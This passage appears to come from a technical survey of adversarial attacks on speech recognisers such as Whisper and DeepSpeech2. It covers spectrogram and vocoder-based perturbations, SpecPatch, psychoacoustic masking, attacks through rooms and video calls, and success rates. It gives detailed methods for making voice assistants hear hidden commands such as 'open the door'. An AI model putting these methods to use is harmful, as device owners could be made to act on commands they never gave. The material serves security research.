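Whisper's front end computes more magnitudes than there are samples, so the magnitudes cannot all vary independently. Pooling them into mel bands leaves fewer values than samples, so that limit no longer applies, and a small edit to the log-mel spectrogram of a real recording may well have a matching waveform.

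An attacker making large edits can't draw a pattern with sharp edges in time, because every sample in a Whisper frame also belongs to the frame before or after it. A loud frame therefore can't stand between two silent ones. Even a click of one sample, the shortest possible sound, appears in both neighbouring frames when it falls in the middle of a frame. It is only about 20 decibels weaker there, and Whisper's features cover a range of 80 decibels.

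### Estimating the phase

The standard way to turn edited magnitudes into sound is an algorithm that Griffin and Lim published in 1984, and *GLA-Grad++* (2025) still describes it as widely used. It begins with the desired magnitudes $A$ and random phases, and converts them into a waveform. It then computes the spectrogram of that waveform, keeps the phases, puts the desired magnitudes back and repeats:

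$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{iSTFT}\big(A\,e^{j\varphi^{(i)}}\big), \qquad \varphi^{(i)} = \text{phase of } \mathrm{STFT}\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

When overlapping frames give different values for the same sample, the conversion into sound takes a weighted average of them. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains that the method can recover phases only because the frames overlap.

In the three-sample example, each phase is a plus or minus sign. If all the signs start as plus, the request $(2, 0)$ gives the samples $(1, 1)$ and the request $(0, 0)$ gives $(0, 0)$. The two frames give $b$ the values 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The resulting waveform $(1, 0.5, 0)$ has the magnitudes $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and further rounds don't change it. No waveform comes closer to the request in total squared error, but both cells of the frame that was meant to be silent are a third as strong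 as the loudest cell.

*Consistent independent low-rank matrix analysis for determined blind source separation* compares the effect of making a spectrogram consistent to smoothing it along both time and frequency. Smoothing removes fine detail first, and an attacker's program that adjusts each cell without regard to its neighbours tends to produce fine detail. The pattern meant to produce the target may therefore be largely gone when the recogniser analyses the rebuilt sound.

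The algorithm can also fail to find a matching waveform when one exists. The samples $(2, 1, 2)$ have the magnitudes $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$. Starting from those magnitudes with all signs plus, the algorithm arrives at $(2, 1.5, 1)$, whose magnitudes are $(3.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.5, 0.5)$, and stays there. It is stuck in a local minimum because its steps never increase the error.

*Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) reports that even with real recordings, the algorithm often fails to recover a signal from its true magnitudes, despite several attempts from different starting points. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) reports that an artificial spectrogram may never yield good audio, however long the program runs.

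### What the rebuilding costs

An attacker who starts from a recording can use its phases instead of guessing them. When Koerich and colleagues rebuilt unaltered music from its magnitudes and original phases, the SNR was above 90 decibels, which is practically perfect. Music rebuilt from altered magnitudes lowered the accuracy of a second network, which takes in raw samples, from 78 to 28 per cent.

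They also rebuilt music from mel spectrograms, using the Griffin-Lim algorithm to estimate the phases. Without any attack, the rebuilt music had an average SNR of 8.7 decibels. The adversarial perturbation was 43 to 44 decibels below the rebuilt music, so the rebuilding error had roughly 3,000 times its energy. The researchers considered this audio too noisy to test. The error is so large that the SNR of the perturbation indicates very little about how the result sounds, although SNR exaggerates the audible damage because it counts every wrong phase as noise, even if it is inaudible.

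Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, made the general case against working on features. The listener hears two changes added together:

$$\eta_{\text{overall}} = \eta_{\text{conversion loss}} + \eta_{\text{adversarial}}$$

Editing features distorts the audio both through the adversarial change and through rebuilding the audio from the features, while an attack on the waveform involves only the adversarial change. One study reproduced an earlier attack on MFCCs and found that rebuilding the audio, before any adversarial change, distorted it as much as a waveform perturbation with an amplitude of 0.101 on the study's scale. The study's own waveform attack reduced all the classifiers to guessing at an amplitude of 0.08. These classifiers identified a speaker's gender, emotion or identity and did not transcribe speech, but the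 argument about rebuilding applies to any task.

Ten people then listened to five clips of each kind:

| Clips | Emotion identified | Gender identified | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform attack | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| White noise at the same level | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from MFCCs, no attack | 84% | 58% | 6% |

Gender had two possible answers, so 58 per cent is close to guessing, as one would expect from features that leave out most of the pitch. MFCCs are an extreme case, however, and are not a fair comparison for spectrograms rebuilt with their original phases. Those also have audible changes. In a small test by Koerich and colleagues, four listeners noticed a difference on average in every pair of original and altered music, though most of them described it as slight background noise.

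Gong and Poellabauer's other objection is that the smallest change to the features is not the smallest change to the sound. Because a log-mel spectrogram uses a logarithmic scale, raising its loudest cell by 1 decibel adds about a quarter of that cell's energy to the sound. Raising a cell 60 decibels below it by 20 decibels changes the features 20 times as much but adds only about 1/2,600 as much energy. A program that minimises the change to the features would make the 1-decibel edit, even though it changes the sound more.

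Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen described a partial remedy in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015), before any of these experiments. They attacked music classifiers by changing magnitudes, but after every gradient step their program converted the result into sound with the original phases and computed a new spectrogram from it, so the next step started from the spectrogram of a real sound. One conversion per step was enough in practice. They made a classifier assign each of ten genres to the same excerpt with at least 90 per cent confidence, in all but one case, at an average SNR of 26.8 decibels. People could hear the changes, but the melody, lyrics and instruments stayed the same.

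Passing the gradient through the front end to the audio samples, as Carlini and Wagner did, avoids producing a spectrogram that matches no real sound, because the program only changes the audio itself. Researchers who attack speech recognisers have mostly worked this way since 2018. The spectrogram is still useful for deciding where a perturbation may go.

### A patch of half a second

*SpecPatch* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a short sound that changes the transcript of a much longer sentence, just as a small sticker in a photograph can change how a classifier labels the whole picture. The sound lasts half a second and stays between 50 and 2,000 Hz. The attack is meant to work while the owner is using the device and may talk over the sound, notice it, or tell the device to stop.

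Their target was DeepSpeech2, a recurrent recogniser that uses CTC, and they had its parameters. CTC makes a short patch difficult. If the patch can affect only the first $K$ of $T$ frames, the probability of the target phrase $p$ is

$$P(p \mid x') = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \left[\prod_{t=1}^{K} q'_t(\pi_t)\right]\left[\prod_{t=K+1}^{T} q_t(\pi_t)\right]$$

where $q'_t$ are the probabilities that the patch can change and $q_t$ are those it cannot. Suppose the user says "close the window and curtains" and the attacker wants "open the door". In the later frames, the network gives high probabilities to the letters of "window and curtains", none of which belong in the target phrase at that point. The second product stays tiny whatever the patch does. Guo and colleagues argue that the gradient then pushes the patch in the wrong direction. After 500 steps, their program had got only as far as "open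 curtains".

The solution, called partial matching, changes the target instead of the patch. The target became "open the door window and curtains". The later frames fit this target without any change, so the program only has to adjust the frames it controls, and it succeeded within 300 steps. Partial matching also lets the patch change words spoken after it ends, because a recurrent network carries information from each frame into later ones. CTC allows such a target because it scores a phrase frame by frame, whether or not the phrase makes sense.

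An attacker doesn't know in advance how the user's sentence will end, so Guo and colleagues added "mute" patches. These are faint pulses, one frame wide, repeated often enough that every step of the network takes in at least one. They optimised the pulses to make the network output only blanks. This makes the rest of the transcript predictable, and the target becomes "open the door" followed by blanks. In examples on the project's web page, the patch alone turned the sentence about the curtains into "open the door window and curtains". For "turn on the lights", the pulses alone produced an empty transcript, and the patch and pulses together produced "open the door".

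To make the patch work over any speech, the researchers optimised it on short clips of single speech sounds, of which they extracted 50,487. By their count, English has only 44 such sounds, far fewer than its sentences. The patch worked better over vowels and nasal sounds such as "m" than over sounds such as "s" and "t". The patch's energy lies at low frequencies, as does most of the energy in vowels and nasals.

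Guo and colleagues compared partial matching with an earlier attack's strategy, using 20 target sentences. The earlier strategy changed fewer than two words even with a 750-millisecond patch. Partial matching changed about four words with a 500-millisecond patch and about six with a 750-millisecond one. They reported that the new commands were 287 per cent longer in words and 200 per cent longer in characters than those from the earlier strategy.

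They then made patches for ten commands and added each one, together with mute pulses, to all 6,300 recordings in a standard collection of read sentences. They counted a success only if the command was the whole transcript. The success rate was 100 per cent for "open the door", 98.5 for "call 911 now", 87.1 for "turn off the kids' wifi" and 86.5 for "what is my password?". The average over the ten commands was 93.8 per cent, although the abstract reports 100 per cent, a rate that only "open the door" reached. The transcript of the user's sentence was wrong in all 63,000 cases.

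The tests in real places also used the command "Open the door". A person spoke into a phone at about 55 decibels while another phone a metre away played the patch, ten times at each volume. The first phone sent the audio to a server running DeepSpeech2, not to a commercial assistant. The background noise was about 44 decibels in a room, 52 in a street and 55 in a dining hall. When the patch was quieter than the room, eight of ten attempts failed. At 10 decibels above the background noise, eight of ten succeeded and the recogniser never output the user's own command. Louder patches succeeded every time.

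In another test, the researchers replaced the user with a loudspeaker so that they could vary the volume of both the speech and the patch. The patch always worked when it was as loud as the speech and never when it was 20 decibels quieter. When both were very loud, the success rate fell to 40 per cent.

These tests matter more than the paper's formulas, which add the patch to the speech spectrogram cell by cell. When two sounds mix, their magnitudes don't simply add. Two waves of strength 1 at the same frequency can combine to anything from 0 to 2, depending on their phases, and an attacker who plays a sound over live speech can't control how the phases line up.

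Ten volunteers took part in two listening tests. In the first, all ten wrote down the original words of every altered recording, and all ten took a patch in an otherwise silent recording for silence. In the second, they pretended to talk to a voice assistant while a phone half a metre away played the sounds. More than 70 per cent didn't notice the short patches, but about half noticed the mute pulses and nine noticed a longer patch made of three short ones. Nobody understood any of the sounds. The pulses, which keep the user from interrupting, are therefore among the easier parts of the attack to notice. They also have to be stronger to silence more sentences, and pulses that worked on 50 sentences had three times the distortion of pulses that worked on ten.

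Guo and colleagues say their attack works only on recurrent networks, because it depends on information passing from frame to frame. They did not test it on a transformer. Attacking Whisper may not require such an elaborate method, since a short sound before the speech was enough in *GhostPrefix*.

### Changing learned features

Neural vocoders have made it much easier to turn features into sound. A neural vocoder is a network that has learned from examples what the waveform of natural speech looks like for given features, so it doesn't have to solve for the missing phases. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a vocoder in an untargeted attack, which makes the transcript wrong without controlling which words appear.

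The features come from WavLM, a network that learned to represent speech from recordings without transcripts. Each frame becomes a long vector describing the speech sound and the voice. With $E$ for this encoder and $V$ for the vocoder, HiFi-GAN, the altered audio is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert} \le 0.1$$

The program runs this audio through Whisper small and adjusts $\delta$ to make the correct transcript less probable. The vocoder is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through Whisper and the vocoder to the features. Every $\delta$ yields a real waveform, and the program evaluates $\delta$ only by that waveform, so the attack avoids the inconsistency that spoils edited spectrograms. WavLM might not recover the edited features exactly from the new audio, but the attack doesn't require this.

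Two penalties keep the audio natural. One discourages abrupt changes in the features from frame to frame, and the other discourages having more energy above 6,000 Hz than the original had. Removing them made the audio sound worse, as expected, but also lowered the error rate. Liao and colleagues think the penalties steer the program towards features that the vocoder can turn into proper speech. The attack takes 50 steps, or about 10 seconds per recording.

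On English audiobook recordings, Whisper small's word error rate rose from 4.75 to 75.43 per cent. Running the features through the vocoder without an attack gave only 6.6 per cent. The conversion loss that Gong and Poellabauer warned about is therefore small here, at least for the recogniser, and nearly all the errors come from $\delta$. When the researchers attacked a version of Whisper small that they had trained further on Mandarin, the share of wrong characters rose from 6.29 to 72.25 per cent.

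The raw error rate isn't what sets the method apart. On an unprotected Whisper small, two ordinary waveform attacks did slightly better, and Raina and colleagues' muting sound reached 99.52 per cent. Its advantages lie in how it fares against defences and in how well it transfers. Audio prepared on Whisper small gave these word error rates on models the program had never used:

| Recogniser | Input | Word error rate |
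|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | Log-mel spectrogram | 52.96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | Raw waveform | 42.12% |
| HuBERT with CTC | Raw waveform | 39.80% |

Liao and colleagues report that their attack beat the strongest competing attack by an average of 26.6 percentage points. By contrast, the waveform perturbations in *Hearing the Unspoken* hardly transferred.

Why the attack transfers is less clear. Liao and colleagues credit the learned features, which describe speech in terms that many recognisers share. But HuBERT, a close relative of WavLM, had the lowest error rate of the three. If shared features were the main reason, one would expect its error rate to be near the top, although the models differ in other ways too. A Mel front end can't explain the result either, since neither HuBERT nor wav2vec 2.0 has one. Perhaps the vocoder limits the program to changes that resemble real variation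 in speech, and those disrupt any recogniser more than hiss does.

Ten volunteers judged 86 per cent of altered clips indistinguishable from the originals when they heard the two as a pair, and found no noticeable distortion in 92 per cent of clips they heard alone. When they typed out the altered speech, their word error rate was 5.47 per cent, whereas Whisper got three quarters of it wrong. Without the volunteers' error rate on the unaltered clips, we can't tell how many of their mistakes the attack caused, but it can't have caused many. Automatic measures of speech quality also changed little, with one falling from 3.07 to 2.95.

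The researchers also played 100 altered sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them indoors on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23 per cent, compared with 7.45 per cent for unaltered speech put through the same process. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had stopped working when played through a loudspeaker, but they had the harder task of producing a chosen sentence. The phone's microphone faced the loudspeaker and the volume never changed, so conditions were easier for the attack than in an ordinary room with people in it.

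Other groups use neural audio codecs, which compress sound into a short series of vectors and rebuild it from them. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) alters the vectors of the EnCodec codec. Compression tends to remove a perturbation added to the waveform, but changing the vectors produces the kind of signal the codec is designed to preserve. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) trains a network to produce such changes directly, so an attacker does not have to optimise each recording separately.

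### Which one suits which attack

| | Samples | Spectrogram cells | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every edit give a real sound? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, through a vocoder |
| What the attacker can cap directly | Peak level and energy | Time and frequency range | Distance from the original features |
| Can it play over live speech? | Yes, if universal | Yes, as a separate sound | No |
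| Chosen words? | Yes, on many models | Yes, on DeepSpeech2 | Not shown by Liao and colleagues |
| Transfer to other recognisers | Rare for chosen words | Not shown by Guo and colleagues | Strong for wrong words |

Editing spectrogram cells is the hardest method to justify. Its one real advantage is control over where the energy goes, and an attacker can get most of that control by optimising samples and filtering the perturbation. SpecPatch itself ends up as a sound with limits on its length and frequencies. It worked because of the choice of target phrase, which would help a patch made of samples just as much.

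Editing the audio samples is still the best choice for an attacker who wants particular words and has the model's parameters. Almost all the evidence for targeted attacks on Whisper and similar models comes from this approach. The program of Liao and colleagues could in principle aim for a phrase if it used a targeted loss, since the gradient already reaches the features. But it is unclear whether the result would still sound like the original sentence. A listener has to hear one sentence while the recogniser outputs another, and that may be harder to achieve with a vocoder designed to produce clear speech than by choosing every sample freely.

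An attacker who edits learned features also has no direct limit on how loud the change is. The vocoder rebuilds the whole recording, so the difference between the old and new waveforms includes harmless phase shifts, and an SNR would be of little use. Liao and colleagues therefore compared attacks by estimated speech quality. The attacker must also control the whole recording, because all of it is rebuilt. The method suits someone who uploads a video or publishes a speech and wants automatic transcripts to fail, but it doesn't work against a person speaking to a phone, because the original voice would still reach the microphone.

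## Can the changes go unheard and still work in a room?

A limit on a perturbation's peak or energy poorly predicts whether people will hear it. A hiss that is obvious in a pause can be inaudible under a loud vowel, so an attacker who knows where the ear is least sensitive can put a stronger perturbation there. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker makes the perturbation harder to hide, because it has to be louder to still work after a microphone records it.

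### What a loud sound hides

A loud sound masks quieter sounds, making them inaudible, if they are close to it in frequency and come at the same time or shortly before or after. MP3 encoders use a model of hearing to find the parts of the music that listeners wouldn't miss, and store those parts coarsely or leave them out. An attacker can use the same kind of model to calculate, for every cell of a spectrogram, the threshold below which added sound should go unheard.

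Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use a simple version that covers masking across frequencies. They cut the recording into frames of 128 milliseconds and rescale the levels so that the strongest frequency is at 96 decibels. A peak in the spectrum counts as a masker if people could hear it in silence and nothing within half a Bark of it is stronger. (The Bark scale follows human hearing, much like the mel scale, and divides the range up to 16,000 Hz into 24 bands.) A masker at position $b_m$ on this scale, with a level of $p$ decibels, hides sound at position $b$ up to the level

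$$T(b) = p - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_m - s\,|b - b_m|$$

The slope $s$ is 27 for sounds lower than the masker and $27 - 0.37\max(p-40,\,0)$ for higher ones. The threshold $\theta$ combines the contributions of all maskers with $A$, the faintest level that people can hear in silence:

$$\theta = 10\log_{10}\Big(10^{A/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\Big)$$

Suppose a frame contains only a steady tone of 1,000 Hz at 96 decibels, and a perturbation adds 50 decibels at each of six frequencies:

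| Frequency | Threshold | Perturbation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 6 dB | 50 dB | 44 dB |
| 800 Hz | 51 dB | 50 dB | none |
| 1,200 Hz | 80 dB | 50 dB | none |
| 2,000 Hz | 59 dB | 50 dB | none |
| 3,000 Hz | 43 dB | 50 dB | 7 dB |
| 5,000 Hz | 25 dB | 50 dB | 25 dB |

The tone hides higher sounds much better than lower ones. At 1,200 Hz, the attacker could add sound with up to a fortieth of the tone's energy. At 500 Hz, the limit is more than 20 million times lower.

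### Putting the threshold into the attack

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from the MP3 model and attacked Kaldi. At each step, their program works out how much room is left in every cell:

$$\Phi = H - D + \lambda$$

Here $H$ is the threshold, $D$ is the current level of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ is an allowance for going over the threshold. The program sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by the result and by a second factor that depends only on the threshold. With a threshold of 40 decibels and an allowance of 20, the limit is 60 decibels. A perturbation at 35 decibels is 25 below the limit and can still grow, but one at 70 is 10 above it, so the program stops changing that cell.

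The allowance makes a large difference. The table gives results for speech after 500 steps (a low WER means success):

| Allowance | WER against the chosen phrase | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds not used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| None | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Some of the change exceeds the hearing threshold even without an allowance, partly because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. The error rate also depends on the timing of the target's speech sounds. With an allowance of 20 decibels, it was 64.3 per cent when the sounds were spread evenly over the recording and 36.4 per cent when Kaldi found the best-fitting alignment.

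The abstract's success rate of up to 98 per cent comes from a test on 100 random pairs of speech recordings and target texts. The program ran for up to 5,000 steps with an allowance of 40 decibels, which lets a perturbation have 10,000 times the energy that the hearing model permits. However, the program also succeeded for 91 of 100 pieces of music with no allowance.

In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners typed out original and altered sentences. They got 12.6 per cent of the words wrong in both cases, and nobody made out the hidden text. In another test, people rated altered clips against the originals. The 27 people whose answers counted rated clips made with thresholds clearly better than clips made without them, but they usually rated the originals higher than both. The altered versions often scored about as well as the original for only one of the nine recordings, a piece of birdsong.

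Qin and colleagues made the threshold part of the loss instead:

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x, \delta)$$

The first term is the usual loss for the target $y$. The second is the average excess over the threshold, which is about 13 decibels for the six frequencies in the example. Energy below the threshold adds nothing to this term. Reducing both terms at once was difficult, so the program first finds a small perturbation that works, much as Carlini and Wagner's does. It then removes the cap on the peak and reduces the excess, raising $\alpha$ as long as the recogniser still outputs the target phrase.

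The attack targeted Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser with an encoder and a decoder. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attacker chose, but it transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

They also recruited 80 people online to compare these recordings with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's method:

| Test | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner | With masking |
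|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The difference between 19 and 23 per cent is not statistically significant. Someone who hears the clip once, without the original for comparison, is therefore unlikely to notice anything. Careful listeners who have both versions can still tell them apart more often than chance would predict.

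Both teams supplied these recordings as files. When Qin and colleagues ran theirs through simulated rooms, not one still produced its target.

### What a room does to a finely tuned pattern

A microphone in a room picks up the direct sound from the loudspeaker and then many echoes of it. If $r[m]$ is what the microphone would record after a single click, the recording of any sound $x$ is

$$y[n] = \sum_m r[m]\,x[n-m]$$

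Engineers call $r$ the room impulse response. Suppose there is only one echo, with half the amplitude of the direct sound, and it travels 34 centimetres further, so it arrives a millisecond later. At 1,000 Hz, a millisecond is a full cycle, so the two waves reinforce each other and the combined amplitude is 1.5 times that of the direct sound. At 500 Hz, it is half a cycle, so the waves partly cancel and the combined amplitude is 0.5 times that of the direct sound. Moving the microphone changes which frequencies the echo strengthens or weakens.

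Recognisers cope with echoes in ordinary speech because many of their training recordings contain them. An optimised perturbation is easier to disrupt, since the program makes it only just strong enough for the recogniser to output the target phrase. An early echo affects the speech and the perturbation equally, and Qin and colleagues rely on this when they compute masking thresholds for the clean recording alone. A late echo carries energy into the following frames. A recogniser's frames are much shorter than the 128 milliseconds used for masking, so an echo can spoil a perturbation's effect on the features while leaving it well hidden.

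Small loudspeakers and microphones cause further trouble by weakening very low and very high frequencies and adding noise. The recogniser's frames also rarely start at the samples that the attacker assumed. Compression is a particular problem for masked perturbations because it discards sounds that people can't hear, and the attacker has hidden the changes among those sounds. When Schönherr and colleagues encoded some of their altered audio as MP3, the recogniser garbled the target text but didn't recover the original text either.

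The usual remedy is to simulate many rooms during the optimisation. *Imperio* (2019) treats the size of the room, the length of its echoes and the positions of loudspeaker and microphone as random variables. Qin and colleagues do much the same and minimise the average loss over rooms $t$:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\ell_{\mathrm{net}}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)\Big]$$

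The perturbation can no longer depend on details that help in one room and fail in the next, so it has to be stronger. They optimised on 1,000 simulated rooms and tested on 100 others:

| Audio in simulated rooms | Exactly the intended transcript | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.4% | 6% |
| Optimised for rooms | 63.0% | 100% |
| Optimised for rooms, with masking | 49.7% | 83% |

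The listeners heard the files without simulated echoes. Masking made the sounds less obvious, but most people still noticed them. The 49.7 per cent success rate seems to exclude the 19 per cent of recordings that stopped working once the program added masking. If so, the rate over all recordings was about 40 per cent.

### Through real loudspeakers

Qin and colleagues say that their audio did not fully work over the air. Other sounds, including hidden voice commands, had already worked that way, and SpecPatch and the vocoder audio from Liao and colleagues later did too. But those attacks did not have to both alter a recording so that the recogniser output a chosen sentence and keep the change inaudible.

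In the physical tests of Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, the attacker hides the command in a song. Songs are easy to spread through video sites and radio, and listeners expect them to contain all kinds of sounds. The team computed the changes on Kaldi and added random noise to the song during the optimisation instead of simulating rooms. They then played the songs in a large meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away and sent the recordings to Kaldi:

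| Loudspeaker | Command to make a card payment | Command to call a number |
|---|---|---|
| Portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| Laptop | 82% | 60% |
| Broadcast equipment | 72% | 70% |

These figures are shares of words, not of whole commands. A payment command with 90 per cent of its words right might still fail.

In the over-the-air attack, the SNR was between 1.3 and 1.7 decibels, so the perturbation had about 70 per cent as much energy as the song. In the file-based attack, the SNR was 14 to 18.6 decibels, so the perturbation had at most 4 per cent of the song's energy, yet Yuan and colleagues describe the over-the-air perturbation as slightly larger. In a survey of 204 people, about 65 per cent noticed something abnormal in the over-the-air versions. Many blamed the loudspeaker, and none recognised a word of the command.

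The songs also worked on products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese company whose models the team could not inspect. When the team played the songs through a loudspeaker, iFLYTEK's phone app recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time, but never "airplane mode on".

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports complete success through both loudspeakers and radio, and no listener heard a target phrase. Qin and colleagues point out that the target phrases had only two or three words and that one perturbation was louder than the original audio.

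Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, combined masking with simulated rooms, played the resulting attacks in several real environments and called them "virtually imperceptible". Later researchers have been less confident. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses a more detailed hearing model and includes physical tests and a listening study. It also cites an earlier attack that worked at up to six metres without a line of sight. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, still does not consider the 2023 attack truly imperceptible.

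Protopopov attacked wav2vec 2.0 with a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's built-in microphone, using more than 700 simulated rooms at once. Each result comes from playing one sound ten times:

| Simulation during optimisation | No masking: exact phrase | No masking: WER | Some masking: exact phrase | Some masking: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 of 10 | 44% | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| No loudspeaker or microphone | 0 of 10 | 45% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
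| No rooms | 0 of 10 | 86% | 0 of 10 | 87% |
| No shifts in timing | 0 of 10 | 83% | 1 of 10 | 24% |

Word error rates are measured against the target phrase. Simulating rooms improved the results most. Masking also improved them, although Protopopov had expected it to weaken the attack. The cause may be longer optimisation rather than the masking itself. Without masking, the program stopped as soon as the recogniser output the target in every simulated room, which took about an hour. With masking, it ran for 11.5 hours and had to succeed in all the rooms again each time the masking became stricter.

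Even the best sound was audible as noise. The program had reached only 15 per cent of the planned weight on masking, and the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with that weight.

### Over an internet call

An attacker can reach a voice assistant from another building. In *When Evil Calls* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the attacker joins a video call and plays a sound, which comes out of another participant's loudspeaker and reaches a voice assistant nearby. The calling software compresses the audio, suppresses what it classifies as noise, removes some frequencies and loses some packets. When the team sent sounds made with earlier methods through Zoom, most of those methods, including CommanderSong, failed ten times out of ten.

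The attack is black-box and uses only the final transcript. The program starts with a spoken command mixed into an everyday noise, such as a siren, then makes the mixture more like the noise alone while keeping the command in the transcript. It sends up to 1,500 versions through the call to estimate which changes help. A masking model helps choose the noise. Sirens and aircraft cover a wide, continuous range of frequencies, while typing and birdsong leave gaps where the command would stand out.

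When the researchers fed the audio from the call directly to four commercial transcription services, all ten sounds worked for every combination of service and calling program. They then tested Google Assistant with real loudspeakers in a meeting room and a bedroom. Adding up two rooms and two loudspeakers gives 40 sounds at each distance:

| Distance | Worked at first attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
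|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| 1 m | 23 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| 1.5 m | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

These rooms were fairly quiet. When someone was talking on the call, only one sound in ten worked at the first attempt, though all ten worked within ten attempts. The results were similar when someone was talking in the room. The attacker can't solve this by turning up the volume, because the call software would then highlight them as the speaker. If the attacker could guess what the other person would say, such as a greeting, and prepared the sounds for it, three in ten worked at the first attempt and nine in ten within three attempts. A very poor connection also cut the success rate. With Microsoft's Cortana, it fell from eight in ten to three in ten at the first attempt.

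The average signal-to-noise ratio was mostly between 11 and 15 decibels in the quiet tests and about 6 when people were talking. Ninety-five people listened to one sound for each calling program, and at most 1.1 per cent could tell what the command was for any of the sounds. But 48 per cent thought someone was talking in the background of the Skype sound. About 62 per cent of the listeners were not native English speakers, which may have made the commands harder to understand.

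### Does a sound have to be inaudible?

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that an altered sound can be audible as long as it is plausible, meaning that it could have come from an innocent source. Someone near a voice assistant has no original to compare the sound to. A siren in a video call, for example, is easy to hear but doesn't make people think of an attack. They add that nobody can prove a sound inaudible, because whether someone hears it depends on the listener's training, the equipment, the volume and the noise in the room.

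The researchers tested systems that identify speakers, not speech recognisers, but their listening test is relevant to both. They gave 119 people six examples of normal and abnormal audio, then asked them to rate 30 clips. About 94 per cent rated a later version of the CommanderSong attack as abnormal. However, plausibility depends on the setting. The researchers had telephone banking in mind, where any song would be suspicious, but a song would not be suspicious in a café.

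People rated noisy but genuine recordings as abnormal 46 per cent of the time. They rated clean speech with quiet perturbations as normal almost as often as unaltered clean speech, and more often than randomly chosen genuine recordings. The comparison with random recordings favours the attacks because the researchers chose clean speech to alter.

A sound that gets past listeners can still leave traces in the spectrogram. Travers and colleagues give two examples:

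- Attackers who edit a full spectrogram directly usually break the mirror symmetry between its upper and lower bins, and one line of code can detect this. The check does not catch attacks on audio samples, such as those with masking, because their spectrograms are always symmetrical.
- Some attackers put their changes between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, where people hear less well. Real recording equipment weakens those frequencies, so a lot of energy there is suspicious. In one test, such an attack had reduced a speaker-identification model's accuracy to 31.3 per cent, and simply removing everything above 7,000 Hz brought it back to 79.3.

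An attacker can take such checks into account. The team's own attack penalises changes to the spectrogram as well as to the sound. For the same damage to the model, it halved the change in the spectrogram but needed a perturbation about 25 per cent larger in amplitude. Listeners found the result about as plausible as an ordinary attack's.

### Disturbing speech as it happens

Masking thresholds and optimised perturbations both require the recording in advance, which someone trying to disrupt the transcription of a live conversation does not have. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes a program that transcribes the first few seconds of speech and uses a language model, Llama 3, to predict the next words. A small network then turns the sound and the text into a three-second perturbation with a hundredth of the energy of the speech it covers. The attack makes the transcript less accurate but does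 not control which words appear in it. The researchers tested it only on files and left over-the-air tests to future work.

At best, the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2 to 35.6 per cent. White noise of the same energy had almost no effect. But the 35.6 per cent assumes that the program needs no time to compute, while the real one took 0.6 seconds on average. Averaging the reported word error rates over the four lengths of speech that the program could listen to first gives a clearer picture:

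| Delay | Sound and predicted text | Sound only | One fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

With a realistic delay, the predicted text adds only two or three percentage points. It is also unclear whether the text helps because the predictions are good. When the researchers replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's transcript of what the person said next, the attack became weaker in every test without a delay.

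## Which outputs are easiest to force?

Silence was the easiest output to force in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 tests. Whisper's decoder makes it easier still, because a single token ends the transcript. Silence is also the obvious target for an attacker who wants to disrupt a live conversation. A sound computed in advance can work whatever speech follows it, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what people will say next.

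### A sound for end-of-text

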